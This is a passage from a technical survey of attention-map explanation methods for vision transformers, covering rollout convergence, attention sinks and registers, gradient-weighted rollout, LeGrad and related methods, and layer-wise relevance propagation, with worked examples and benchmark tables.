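If attention is perfectly even, κ(A) is 0 and the rollout over L layers has a κ of exactly rᴸ. This is the weight on the path with no attention steps, the only path that distinguishes one token from another here. For 12 layers, rᴸ is 0.0002 at r = 0.5 and 0.28 at r = 0.9.

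A layer can also converge faster than the limit suggests. If two tokens attend only to each other, κ(A) is 1, but with r = 0.5 both rows become (0.5, 0.5) and κ drops to 0. Rola proved that a layer reaches the limit exactly when, for some pair of tokens with the most dissimilar rows, each attends to itself at least as much as the other attends to it. Among the patch tokens of three DINOv2 models, this condition failed in only 10 of 24,576 combinations of image and layer. In ViT-B/16, it failed in 36% of combinations, but mostly by small amounts.

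### How fast it happens in trained models

Biccari and colleagues measured κ in their age-prediction models, which have one token for each of 72 metabolic measurements. They trained three models at each depth. R² is the share of the variation in age that the model explains. The last column shows what perfectly even attention would give.

| Layers | κ of the rollout | R² | κ with even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
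| 3 | 0.17 | 0.694 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.687 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.692 | 0.00049 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.686 | 0.000031 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.689 | 0.00000095 |

The coefficient roughly halves with each layer, almost as fast as with even attention. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from setting r to 0.5 and adding layers, not from anything specific the models learned. The figures are for rollouts averaged over the test set, and averaging tends to lower κ, so the rollout for a single person may have converged less.

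Convergence seems to be slower in vision transformers than in these models. Over 512 photos, Rola found a κ of 0.093 for the averaged rollout of DINOv2-S and 0.075 for DINOv2-B, which both have 12 layers, and 0.0022 for the 24-layer DINOv2-L. That is an average reduction of about a fifth per layer instead of a half. The average κ for single images must be at least this high, and Rola's layer-by-layer limits put it at no more than 0.44, 0.36 and 0.065, respectively. A 12-layer rollout may thus keep noticeable differences between tokens, while a 24-layer one keeps few. Rola removed [CLS] and other special tokens from the matrices before multiplying them, so the figures apply to the patch maps and are only indirect evidence about the [CLS] row. They also don't cover decoders, where causal masks change what κ measures.

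### What is left in a converged map

When κ is close to 0, every row of R is close to the average row, which is the column sums of R divided by the number of tokens. The [CLS] row then mostly shows which input tokens all the tokens attend to, directly or through other tokens, and it gives little information about what [CLS] in particular attends to.

The common row still depends on the image and doesn't have to be uniform. Biccari and colleagues point out that κ is 0 both when every token reads equally from all the others and when every token reads only from the first one. In their trained models, the common row was fairly uniform, and moving 7–8% of its weight would have made it completely uniform. In randomly initialized models, it was closer still to uniform.

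Convergence also reduces the influence of the upper layers, so the lowest layers largely determine the map. Suppose the rollout through the first 12 layers of a 24-layer model has a κ of 0.05. The other 12 layers can only average rows that already agree to within 5%, so they can move at most 5% of the weight in the [CLS] row. Yet [CLS] may receive much of its information in those layers, as it does in the second half of ViT-B/16.

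One can check for this on a particular image by taking half the sum of the absolute differences between the [CLS] row and the average row. A result of 0.02 means that only 2% of the weight is specific to [CLS]. The check requires the full product, since the faster single-row calculation doesn't give the other rows.

### Converged rollout, working model

The rollout can converge without the model's hidden states converging to nearly the same vector for every token, as in DINOv2-L. Rola notes that this model's patch features work for segmentation and for estimating the depth of each pixel, which would be impossible if all the patches had the same features.

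The steady R² of the age-prediction models is weaker evidence, because those models average their tokens before predicting and could in principle work even if all the final token vectors were identical.

The difference must come from the parts of the network that rollout leaves out. Rola cites a 2021 result by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas that hidden states collapse extremely quickly in a network made only of attention. Residual connections and feed-forward sublayers prevent this. A κ near 0 is therefore a problem with the map and doesn't mean that the model's hidden states no longer distinguish the patches.

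### Attention sinks in a rollout map

An attention sink is a token that many others attend to heavily even though it carries little information about its own part of the image. The outlier patches in DINOv2 fit this description. Darcet and colleagues found that the final vectors of these patches are about ten times as long as normal ones. The outliers appeared only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, and only after a third of the training.

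Whether a map of widely read tokens highlights a sink depends on which layers the sink appears in. For example, a model might have 12 layers and 197 tokens. In half of the layers, every token gives 30% of its attention to one background patch and spreads the rest evenly over all the tokens. In the other half, every token spreads all its attention evenly.

| Map | Layers with the sink | Score of the sink | Score of any other patch | Ratio |
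|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 7–12 | 0.304 | 0.0036 | 85 |
| Rollout, r = 0.5 | 1–6 | 0.299 | 0.0036 | 84 |
| Rollout, r = 0.5 | 7–12 | 0.0097 | 0.0051 | 1.9 |
| Rollout, r = 0.9 | 7–12 | 0.078 | 0.0033 | 24 |
| Rollout from layer 7 only, r = 0.5 | 7–12 | 0.299 | 0.0035 | 85 |

A sink in the lower layers dominates the map because its content spreads to every token before the upper layers. A sink in the upper layers nearly disappears at r = 0.5. By the time other tokens attend to it, its vector is a mixture of all the patches, and rollout distributes its score among them. Setting r = 0.9 amounts to assuming that the sink has kept much of its original content, so the bright spot returns. That bright spot is misleading if the patch has discarded its local content, as the probes of DINOv2 suggest.

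The outliers in DINOv2 appear a third of the way through the network or later, so full rollout should dim them compared with raw attention. The dimming will be weaker than in the example because attention in real models is less even.

The order of multiplication matters here too. In *ASAP*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved that a token that receives above-average attention from every other token gains weight from layer to layer, up to a limit. But they multiply each new layer on the right, the reverse of standard rollout. In the example, that order gives the late sink 0.299 instead of 0.0097.

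This suits their goal of speeding up a model by finding the sink and merging the tokens whose rows resemble its row. They stop multiplying once the sink has emerged, typically at layer 8 or 9 of 12 in DeiT, so that the rows don't become too similar. DeiT-Base lost 0.12 percentage points of accuracy while using 35% less computation. With a single layer's matrix instead of the product, it lost 2.37 points. But the proof about sinks doesn't apply to an ordinary rollout map.

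### Moving the sinks out of the image

Darcet and colleagues removed the outlier patches by training models with registers, extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any patch. The model can use them for global information and discards them at the output. One register was enough to clear the visible artefacts in DINOv2, though the researchers used four in most experiments.

They then ran LOST, a method that finds objects without labels, on the models' features. With registers, its score on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photos rose from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT-III. It fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, for OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions. LOST used the models' features rather than rollout maps, so these results are only indirect evidence that registers improve rollout maps.

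According to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), DINOv3 also adopted registers after a comparison with other ways of handling outliers, though some researchers argue that registers don't resolve every artefact. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining models that were trained without registers by editing the activations of the neurons that create the outliers.

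A rollout for a model with registers has to drop their scores from the final map, just as it drops the score of [CLS]. Rola instead removes registers from every matrix before multiplying. This deletes all the routes that pass through a register and rescales what remains, so a patch whose information reached [CLS] mainly through a register would lose most of its score. Dropping the scores at the end is therefore safer for a heatmap.

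### Leaving out layers

Starting the product at a later layer reduces the number of multiplications and removes the earlier layers, which influence a converged map most. Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* because they wanted a small model on a phone or sensor to choose which patches to send to a large model on a server.

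In DeiT-Tiny, which has 12 layers, the attention of [CLS] was noisy in the early layers, focused on the main object in the middle ones and shifted towards the background in the last ones. Each candidate starting layer was tested by having DeiT-Tiny select the top 60, 80 or 100 of 196 patches and having DeiT-III-Large classify the image from those patches alone. Starting at layer 7 worked best overall, with higher accuracy than full rollout or last-layer attention over most of the range of interest. The same held for DeiT-Small, starting at layer 5, and for DeiT-Base, starting at layer 7.

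This is good evidence that the early layers made the selection worse, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a second model, DeiT-III-Large, did the classifying. The patches that are useful to it may not be the ones DeiT-Tiny relied on.

In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) also leave out the lower half of the network, but replace the product with a sum. In a 12-layer model, their method applies an explanation technique to layers 7 to 12, then to layers 8 to 12, and so on up to layer 12 alone, and adds up the maps. They tested it on three vision transformers, two trained on ImageNet and one on bone X-rays, using deletion, insertion and segmentation tests. It improved several methods that normally rely on rollout, including GlobEnc and ALTI. A version that sums over all the layers also helped, so part of the gain comes from adding instead of multiplying.

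Mehri and colleagues blame rollout's weak results partly on "vanishing attributions", in which multiplying small numbers repeatedly leaves scores near zero. ALTI combined by rollout gave almost entirely blank maps on a ViT-Base with 8 by 8 patches and did worse than random scores. This problem is separate from convergence, in which the rows become identical. Standard rollout can converge, but the scores in a row can't all fade to zero because they always sum to 1.

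Keeping only the last layer can produce a worse map than full rollout. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, full rollout on a 12-layer ViT-Tiny scored 0.211 on the deletion test, while last-layer attention scored 0.367 (lower is better). The last-layer version's lack of a residual connection can't explain the gap, because adding one would scale all the patch scores equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Last-layer attention also did worse than rollout on a second dataset, MVTec.

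The best starting layer probably depends on the model's sinks as well as its noisy layers. In the sink example, starting at layer 7 leaves out the mixing in earlier layers and raises the late sink's score from 1.9 to 85 times that of another patch, as high as in raw attention. The DeiT results therefore may not hold for a large DINOv2 model without registers, where starting late could bring back the bright background spots that full rollout dims.

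## Weighting attention by gradients to explain one class

A rollout map depends on the residual weight, the head fusion and the starting layer, but it is the same for every class. To explain one class, a method can multiply each attention weight by the gradient of that class's score with respect to that weight. The method keeps some weight on connections whose strengthening would raise the score and usually removes those that would lower it.

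### What the gradient of an attention weight measures

Let y be the model's score for the chosen class before the final softmax (the logit). The gradient ∂y/∂A_ij is the rate at which y changes as the attention weight from token i to token j increases, with the other weights in the layer held fixed. If a weight is 0.4 and its gradient is 2, raising the weight to 0.41 raises the score by about 0.02. Multiplying the weight by its gradient gives 0.8, which estimates how much the score would fall if the weight were set to zero.

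A head's output is AV, so the gradient has a simple form:

∂y/∂A_ij = g_i · v_j

Here v_j is the value vector of token j, and g_i is the gradient of y with respect to the head's output for token i. The gradient with respect to the attention weight is large when v_j is long and points in a direction that raises the class score. It also depends on the later feed-forward sublayers and the classifier, which rollout leaves out.

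*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) distinguishes sensitivity, which a gradient measures, from saliency, which also depends on the actual input. An attention weight near zero can have a large gradient, which means only that the connection would matter if the model used it. Multiplying the gradient by the weight removes such cases.

The simplest methods only combine attention with gradients. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) multiplies last-layer attention by its gradient, and *Grad-SAM* (2022) combines attention and gradients from several layers of BERT.

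### The self-attention rule

In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, put gradient-weighted attention into the rollout product. For each layer they compute

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and ⁺ means setting negative results to zero. The whole procedure goes like this:

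1. Run the model and keep every attention matrix.
2. Backpropagate the score of the chosen class, which gives a gradient for every attention weight.
3. Compute Ā for each layer.
4. Start with R = I. From the layer nearest the input to the last one, replace R with R + ĀR.
5. Take the [CLS] row of R and drop the entries for special tokens.

Since R + ĀR = (I + Ā)R, this is the rollout product with new matrices and no division by the row sums. With a Hugging Face ViT loaded with basic attention, it takes a few lines:

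```python
out = model(image, output_attentions=True)
grads = torch.autograd.grad(out.logits[0, target], out.attentions)
R = torch.eye(197)
for A, G in zip(out.attentions, grads):      # nearest the input first
    R = R + (A * G).clamp(min=0).mean(dim=1)[0] @ R
heatmap = R[0, 1:].reshape(14, 14)
```

Explaining another class requires another backward pass but no new forward pass. Later papers often call this rule GAE or CheferCAM; *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) uses the first name. The original paper also includes rules for co-attention, in which text and image tokens attend to each other.

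### Two classes in the three-token example

Suppose every layer-1 gradient in the three-token example is 1, so Ā for that layer equals A. After the first update, the rows of R are (1.4, 0.3, 0.3) for [CLS], (0, 2, 0) for patch a and (0, 0.8, 1.2) for patch b. In layer 2, [CLS] attends to the three tokens with weights (0, 0.2, 0.8).

| Layer-2 gradients for [CLS] | [CLS] row of Ā | Final scores ([CLS], a, b) |
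|---|---|---|
| Class 1: (0, 1, −1) | (0, 0.2, 0) | (1.4, 0.7, 0.3) |
| Class 2: (0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0.8) | (1.4, 0.94, 1.26) |

For class 1, [CLS] keeps only its connection to a, which adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to a's score. For class 2, [CLS] keeps only its connection to b, which adds 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 to b's score and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to a's, because b attended to a in layer 1. The attention weights are the same in both cases, but patch a scores higher for class 1 and patch b for class 2. In a real model, the layer-1 gradients would also differ between the classes.

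The totals also differ, at 2.4 and 3.6. The scores are no longer shares of a fixed total, so they can rank patches within one map but can't be compared between classes.

### Why long paths hardly count

Multiplying out the product for L layers gives

R = I + Σ Ā_l + Σ Ā_l Ā_m + …

where the second sum runs over all pairs with layer l above layer m. The first sum covers paths with one attention step, the second covers paths with two, and so on. Chefer and colleagues note that multiplying by gradients typically makes the values small, and products of small numbers are much smaller still.

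If every row of Ā sums to s, the one-step paths in a 12-layer model have a total weight of 12s and the two-step paths have 66s². One-step paths make up 0.3% of the weight on paths with at least one attention step when s = 1, 56% when s = 0.1, and 95% when s = 0.01. At s = 0.01, the map is therefore close to the sum of the [CLS] rows of Ā over all the layers. The same happens in plain rollout with a high residual weight, since a row sum of 0.01 is equivalent to a residual weight of about 0.99.

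The size of the gradients can therefore change the ranking. If every gradient in the three-token example is 1, the scores for a and b are 1.34 and 1.26, as in rollout without the division. If every gradient is 0.01, the scores are 0.0051 and 0.0110, so b scores more than twice as high as a. Explaining the class probability instead of the logit could cause such a change, because the gradient of the probability contains the factor p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when the model is 99% confident.

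The product also counts later layers twice. The gradient of a layer-1 weight already includes the later layers' effect, but for a path through patch b, the rule multiplies by the layer-2 weight again. This double counting makes long paths count even less and suggests that adding up the layers may be the more natural way to use these gradients.

Even without gradients, the product of the layers' attention matrices can contribute little. *From Transformer to Biology* (2024) expanded plain rollout for a two-layer Pac-Man model and found that leaving out this product, the two-step term, barely changed the scores. Multiplying two ordinary attention matrices doesn't reduce the total weight, so the term was probably spread thinly over many of the 225 tokens.

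### Deletion results on ImageNet

Chefer and colleagues repeated their 2020 deletion test with the new rule. The table shows the earlier scores for raw attention and rollout and adds scores for the class-specific methods, which here explain the class the model predicted. Their scores change slightly when they explain the correct class instead.

| Method | Positive test (lower is better) | Negative test (higher is better) |
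|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM, last attention layer | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Gradients with LRP weights | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Gradients only (the rule above) | 17.32 | 54.61 |

Partial LRP uses relevance propagation to weight the heads of the last layer. The method with LRP weights, which Chefer and colleagues published in 2020, multiplies the gradients by propagated relevance instead of attention. Each of the two gradient-weighted methods does better on one test by less than half a point, so Chefer and colleagues reasonably conclude that ViT doesn't need the extra relevance calculation.

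Rollout scores surprisingly close to the gradient-weighted method. Going from raw attention to rollout improves the score on the negative test by 7.55 points, and adding gradients improves it by another 1.51. On the positive test, the gains are 3.94 and 2.73. Most ImageNet photos show one main object, so a map that finds the object can do well without distinguishing between classes.

Grad-CAM comes from convolutional networks, where it weights each feature channel by its average gradient. The version in the table weights the heads of the last attention layer in the same way. It has the worst scores even though it uses gradients, so gradients alone don't guarantee a good map.

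### Adding up the layers

*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradients alone, without the attention weights and without multiplying matrices across layers. For each layer, it averages the token vectors, applies the classifier to the average, and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to that layer's attention. It then sets negative gradients to zero and averages over heads and reading tokens, and finally over layers.

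The LeGrad paper repeated the 2021 test and got almost the same figures for the older methods. LeGrad scored 15.20 on the positive test and 54.72 on the negative one, compared with 17.30 and 54.68 for the 2021 rule. The gap was wider on OpenCLIP models. Each table cell gives the area for the positive test, followed by the area for the negative test.

| Model | Raw attention | Rollout | 2021 rule | LeGrad |
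|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 20.23 / 46.97 | 23.03 / 44.36 | 18.66 / 47.91 | 15.06 / 50.24 |
| ViT-L/14 | 23.49 / 47.14 | 29.46 / 40.46 | 20.67 / 49.69 | 15.98 / 53.11 |
| ViT-H/14 | 29.25 / 54.42 | 32.91 / 49.37 | 26.17 / 56.55 | 19.30 / 60.02 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 31.25 / 56.56 | 48.72 / 38.44 | 29.21 / 57.95 | 21.33 / 62.62 |

Rollout does worse than raw attention on all four models, and by far the worst on the largest, which has 2.5 billion parameters, so its good result on ViT-Base doesn't carry over. This is consistent with rollout converging in deep models, though the test doesn't isolate that cause. The 2021 rule does better than raw attention on all four models, but Bousselham and colleagues found that its maps have the same bright background spots as raw attention. LeGrad suppresses these spots because their gradients are small.

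The distinction between sensitivity and saliency implies that leaving out the attention weights should make the explanation worse, so LeGrad's advantage may come from its other changes. One of these is giving each layer its own class score. On ViT-L/14, with the correct class as the target, this change reduced the positive area from 19.95 to 15.23 (lower is better).

On ViT-B/16, LeGrad processed 96 images per second and the 2021 rule processed 21. Bousselham and colleagues attribute the difference to LeGrad summing matrices instead of multiplying them. That seems doubtful, because the multiplications add only about 0.5% to the arithmetic of the forward pass. Differences in the code are a more likely cause.

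*Attention Guided CAM* (AG-CAM; Leem and Seo, 2024) also sums over layers but keeps an attention factor. It uses only the [CLS] rows and multiplies the positive gradients by the sigmoid of the raw attention scores instead of their softmax, because softmax exaggerates peaks. Scores of 2 and −2 differ by a factor of 55 after softmax and 7 after the sigmoid, so the gradients have more influence on the map. On ImageNet, with areas on a scale from 0 to 1, AG-CAM scored 0.161 on the positive test and 0.530 on the negative one, compared with 0.205 and 0.474 for rollout.

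### What removing negative values loses

In their 2020 method, Chefer and colleagues kept only positive products so that the map would show positive relevance, and the 2021 rule does the same. This discards evidence against the class and also prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. If two heads give a background patch +0.3 and −0.3, their average is zero, but clipping the negative value to zero raises the average to 0.15. Over many heads and layers, the background can accumulate a positive score.

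"Gradient Rollout", a variant in *BEE* (2024), keeps the negative values. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* compares three versions of the 2021 rule: positive gradients only, signed gradients and absolute gradients. Absolute gradients highlighted objects but didn't distinguish their classes. Signed gradients worked well on photos with two kinds of animal, marking one as evidence for the class and the other as evidence against it, but gave poor maps when the photo showed only one class. The paper attributes this to the 999 other classes, which then have differing effects that may even combine to point to the background.

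To address this, the paper joined each of 5,000 ImageNet photos to a picture of zebras, which served as a competing class, and ran the deletion test. Signed and positive gradients did about equally well on the positive test, but signed gradients were clearly better on the negative one, where using them removed the zebras first. This set-up favours signed maps, since every image contains a competing class.

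An explanation can also compare a class with a competing class by explaining the difference between their scores. One ImageNet photo had the label "kite" (the bird), but the model classified it as a bald eagle. A map of the difference marked the bird's white head as evidence for "kite". The researchers then checked the training data and found many bald eagles labeled "kite".

Keeping signs when multiplying across layers can make evidence against a class count as support for it. Suppose patch b counts against a class because of information it received from patch a in layer 1. The layer-2 gradient for b's contribution is negative. The layer-1 gradient for b's attention to a is also negative, because it already includes the effect of layer 2. Their product is positive, so the path counts as support from a. Adding the layers instead of multiplying them avoids this.

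The gradients' zero point is also partly arbitrary. Attention rows sum to 1, so adding the same vector to every value vector shifts the head's output by a constant, which a change in the layer's bias can undo. The model then computes the same function, but every gradient in the row shifts by the same amount. In the three-token example, a shift of 2 turns the class 1 gradients (0, 1, −1) into (2, 3, 1). Patch b's score rises from 0.3 to 1.26, although moving attention from a to b would still lower the class score by as much as before.

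Results on clipping negative gradients are mixed. With LeGrad on ViT-L/14, clipping improved the positive test score from 16.80 to 15.23 (lower is better) and the negative test score from 52.01 to 54.48 (higher is better). On ViT-H/14, it improved only the negative score. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) reports gains from keeping the signs. Its method, BiCAM, multiplies attention by signed gradients and sums the last eight of 12 layers. On PASCAL VOC photos containing two classes, BiCAM's gap between the negative and positive areas was 0.463, compared with 0.427 for AG-CAM and 0.148 for rollout.

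For BiCAM, Su and Luo chose settings that outlined objects better over settings that gave a larger gap. Using all 12 layers raised the gap to 0.475, but the maps matched the objects less well. Stronger smoothing of the attention also raised the gap and worsened the match.

### When the gradient is close to zero

A gradient measures the effect of small changes, so it can miss an important connection, a problem called saturation. Suppose a class score is the total evidence for a dog, capped at 1, and the ear and the nose each contribute 0.6. The total is 1.2, so a small change in either contribution doesn't affect the score. Both gradients are zero and the map is blank, even though removing both features would reduce the score from 1 to 0.

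Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) address this problem in *Self-Attention Attribution* by averaging gradients as they scale a layer's attention weights from zero to their actual values. In the dog example, the gradient is 1 until the weights reach 83% of their full size and 0 after that. The average is 0.83, so the ear and nose each score 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the full change in the class score.

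Hao and colleagues use 20 steps per layer, or about 240 forward and backward passes for a 12-layer model. They tested the scores by removing attention heads from BERT. With only the top 10% of heads left, accuracy on the inference task MNLI was about 60%. When heads were chosen by multiplying attention by a single gradient, accuracy was about 40%. The two methods otherwise performed similarly, so the benefit may be small unless very few heads remain.

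The starting point is also questionable, because a layer's attention is never all zero in training. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) points out that this state isn't neutral, since other heads and residual connections usually remain active. Averaging doesn't fully solve saturation either. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) studied the same averaging on image classifiers' inputs and found that the saturated part of the path contributed disproportionately to the scores.

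### Weighting whole heads or tokens

*GMAR* uses gradients only to weight the attention heads. It takes the L1 or L2 norm of each head's gradients and divides it by the sum of the norms over all heads. These weights replace the equal weights in rollout. On a ViT-Large fine-tuned for Tiny-ImageNet, the insertion score rose from 11.97 to 12.16, and the deletion score also improved, as described earlier. Grad-CAM had a better deletion score than *GMAR* (10.09 compared with 10.62) but a worse insertion score (10.75).

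Absolute values discard the sign, so a head that strongly lowers the class score counts as much as one that raises it. The published pseudocode also applies the same set of head weights in every layer, so heads in different layers get the same weight just because they have the same index.

Jo, Jang and Park later tested how much their GMAR map depends on the class. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) compared each method's patch ranking for the predicted class with its ranking for the second most likely class. The difference rounded to 0.000 for both GMAR and rollout.

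Their new method, DAP, weights tokens instead. It computes a Grad-CAM map, rescales it from 0 to 1, and multiplies each token's column in every layer's attention matrix by that token's score before rollout. The table shows results on 800 ImageNet photos. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Method | ViT-B, deletion | ViT-B, insertion | ViT-L, deletion | ViT-L, insertion |
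|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.397 | 0.654 | 0.564 | 0.694 |
| GMAR | 0.396 | 0.653 | 0.565 | 0.686 |
| DAP | 0.249 | 0.755 | 0.398 | 0.798 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.383 | 0.795 |
| AG-CAM | 0.235 | 0.759 | 0.379 | 0.794 |
| LeGrad | 0.242 | 0.754 | 0.343 | 0.805 |

GMAR no longer beats rollout here. DAP does far better than both, but Grad-CAM alone does about as well as DAP. Jo and colleagues also tried multiplying the finished rollout map by the Grad-CAM map once. When they kept only the top 10% of patches, ViT-B retained 62.9% of its original confidence with this single multiplication and 63.3% with full DAP. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from Grad-CAM. AG-CAM and LeGrad, which sum across layers, have the best deletion scores on both models.

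The name Grad-CAM covers several methods, so its strong results don't necessarily contradict its last place in the 2021 table. In Bousselham and colleagues' rerun on ViT-B/16, a version that weights the dimensions of the token vectors scored 26.89 on the positive test, and the version based on last-layer attention scored 33.54. The choice of layer also affects the results. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) also reports that Grad-CAM beat gradient-weighted rollout on four vision transformers, using images of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans.

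## Propagating relevance through every layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, divides up a class score, whereas gradients show how the score would respond to small changes. LRP starts with the whole score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each input of a layer receives a share, called its relevance score, that depends on its contribution.

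### One linear layer

Take a layer with two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and two outputs:

y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 + 2 = 4

y₂ = 2x₁ − x₂ = 4 − 1 = 3

Suppose y₁ receives a relevance of 6 from the layers above, and y₂ receives 3. The basic LRP rule splits each output's relevance in proportion to the terms of its sum. The terms of y₁ are equal, so x₁ and x₂ get 3 each. The terms of y₂ are 4 and −1, so x₁ gets 4/3 of its relevance, or 4, and x₂ gets −1/3 of it, or −1.

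| Input | From y₁ | From y₂ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| x₂ | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum | 6 | 3 | 9 |

In symbols, let z_ij be the contribution of input j to output i, and z_i the sum of all contributions to that output:

R(x_j) = Σ_i (z_ij / z_i) R(y_i)

For each output, the fractions z_ij / z_i add up to 1, so the layer passes on exactly the relevance it received, which is known as the conservation rule. If this holds in every layer, the scores of all the inputs add up to the class score, and a patch with a relevance of 2 accounts for 2 points of that score. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a purely linear network, an input's score also equals the drop in output from setting that input to zero.

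Conservation alone doesn't make a map accurate. Rollout also keeps the total score fixed from layer to layer, but it divides that total poorly.

Two variants of the rule are common. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, which reduces noise. With γ = 0.25, the 4 in y₂ counts as 5, so the relevance of y₂ splits into 3.75 and −0.75 instead of 4 and −1. With a very large γ, only positive contributions count, and the split is 3 and 0. Both variants preserve the total, except for the small part that ε absorbs and the share that belongs to a layer's bias.

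### Where transformers cause trouble

The weights of a linear layer are fixed after training, but attention multiplies two tables that the network computes from the input, the attention weights A and the values V. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 6, and the result has a relevance of 3. The basic rule gives all 3 to the value if we treat the weight as fixed, and all 3 to the weight if we treat the value as fixed. Applying the rule both ways produces a total of 6. Chefer and colleagues proved that the basic rule does not generally preserve the total in a matrix product, and Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, showed that the rule doubles the total. Each attention layer has another product of this kind, between queries and keys.

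Residual connections preserve total relevance but can produce very large scores. If a token's old state is 1,001 in some dimension and the update is −1,000, the new state is 1. A relevance of 1 then splits into 1,001 for the old state and −1,000 for the update. These scores still add up to 1, but they can be far larger than every other score further down the network.

The first uses of LRP in transformers propagated relevance only part of the way from the output back to the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), in which Voita and colleagues measured the importance of heads, stopped the propagation at the heads of the layer of interest. Later papers call this partial LRP.

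### A rollout with different entries

Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method, presented at CVPR in 2021, addresses both problems and then combines the relevance scores across layers using rollout.

Its rule for linear layers handles both positive and negative activations. Earlier LRP rules assumed non-negative activations, but ViT's activation function, GELU, also produces negative values. Chefer and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its weight and keep only the products that are zero or positive. This keeps the contribution of a negative activation with a negative weight but drops the −1 in the example above.

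Wherever two computed tables meet, in a residual addition or a matrix product, the method normalizes the two branches. Let S be the total relevance that arrives, and S_u and S_v the totals that the basic rule gives to branches u and v. Every score in branch u changes to

R̄_u = R_u · |S_u| / (|S_u| + |S_v|) · S / S_u

and branch v gets the same treatment. In the product example, both branches go from 3 to 1.5, which restores the total of 3. In the residual example, 1,001 and −1,000 become 0.50025 and 0.49975.

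This fix has two drawbacks. It gives the update in the residual example half of the positive relevance, even though that update cancelled almost all of the old state. It also limits only the total relevance of each branch. If one dimension has an old state of 1,000 and an update of −999, and another has an old state of −999 and an update of 1,000, each branch already has a total of 1, so the normalization leaves the huge individual scores unchanged.

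The whole procedure goes like this:

1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and all other classes 0, and propagate back through the network. This yields a relevance score for every attention weight in every layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score for every attention weight.
3. Multiply the two, set negative results to zero, average over the heads and add the identity: Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺.
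4. Multiply the matrices of all layers as in rollout, and take the [CLS] row.

Replacing ∇A ⊙ R with A gives ordinary rollout without the division. Step 1 runs through the feed-forward sublayers, residual connections and classifier, but it only supplies better entries for the matrices. The heatmap still comes from multiplying these matrices and still has one score per patch.

### Most of the gain comes from the entries

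Chefer and colleagues tested how well the maps outline objects on 4,276 ImageNet photos with hand-drawn object masks. They marked every pixel above the map's mean as object and compared the result with the mask. The main measure, mIoU, is the overlap between the marked and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the regions and images. The lower rows of the table come from their ablation, which removes parts of the method.

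| Map for ViT-Base | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 67.84 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 73.54 | 55.42 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 57.94 |
| LRP down to the input | 51.09 | 32.89 |
| Full method | 79.70 | 61.95 |
| Full method, attention instead of gradients | 77.66 | 59.88 |
| Last layer only | 78.32 | 59.93 |
| Second layer from the input only | 60.30 | 39.06 |

Neither raw attention nor the last-layer version multiplies matrices across layers. Changing the entries from attention weights to gradient times relevance raises the mIoU by 13.56 points. Multiplying across all the layers adds another 2.02 points, much less than the 9.05 points it adds when the entries are plain attention weights. On the deletion tests, the last-layer version also achieves most of the full method's improvement over raw attention, with 86% on the positive test and 80% on the negative one.

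The size of the entries probably explains part of this. The attention weights of one layer in ViT-Base add up to 12 × 197 = 2,364, because every row of every head sums to 1. Their relevance scores add up to at most 1. Unless the gradients are very large, the terms added to the identity are tiny, so the product is close to a sum over layers, as it is for attention weighted by small gradients.

The versions with and without LRP have nearly the same deletion scores, so relevance also seems to overlap heavily with the gradients. Outlining an object tests whether an explanation is plausible, so a high mIoU is weak evidence of what the classifier used.

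LRP performed poorly when relevance was propagated all the way to the input, which suggested that relevance was useful only inside a rollout. Later work attributed the poor result to the propagation rules instead.

### Treating attention as constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, looked for the layers where relevance is lost. They started from Gradient × Input, which divides relevance the same way as the basic LRP rule in a linear layer without a bias, and then checked whether other layers changed the total relevance.

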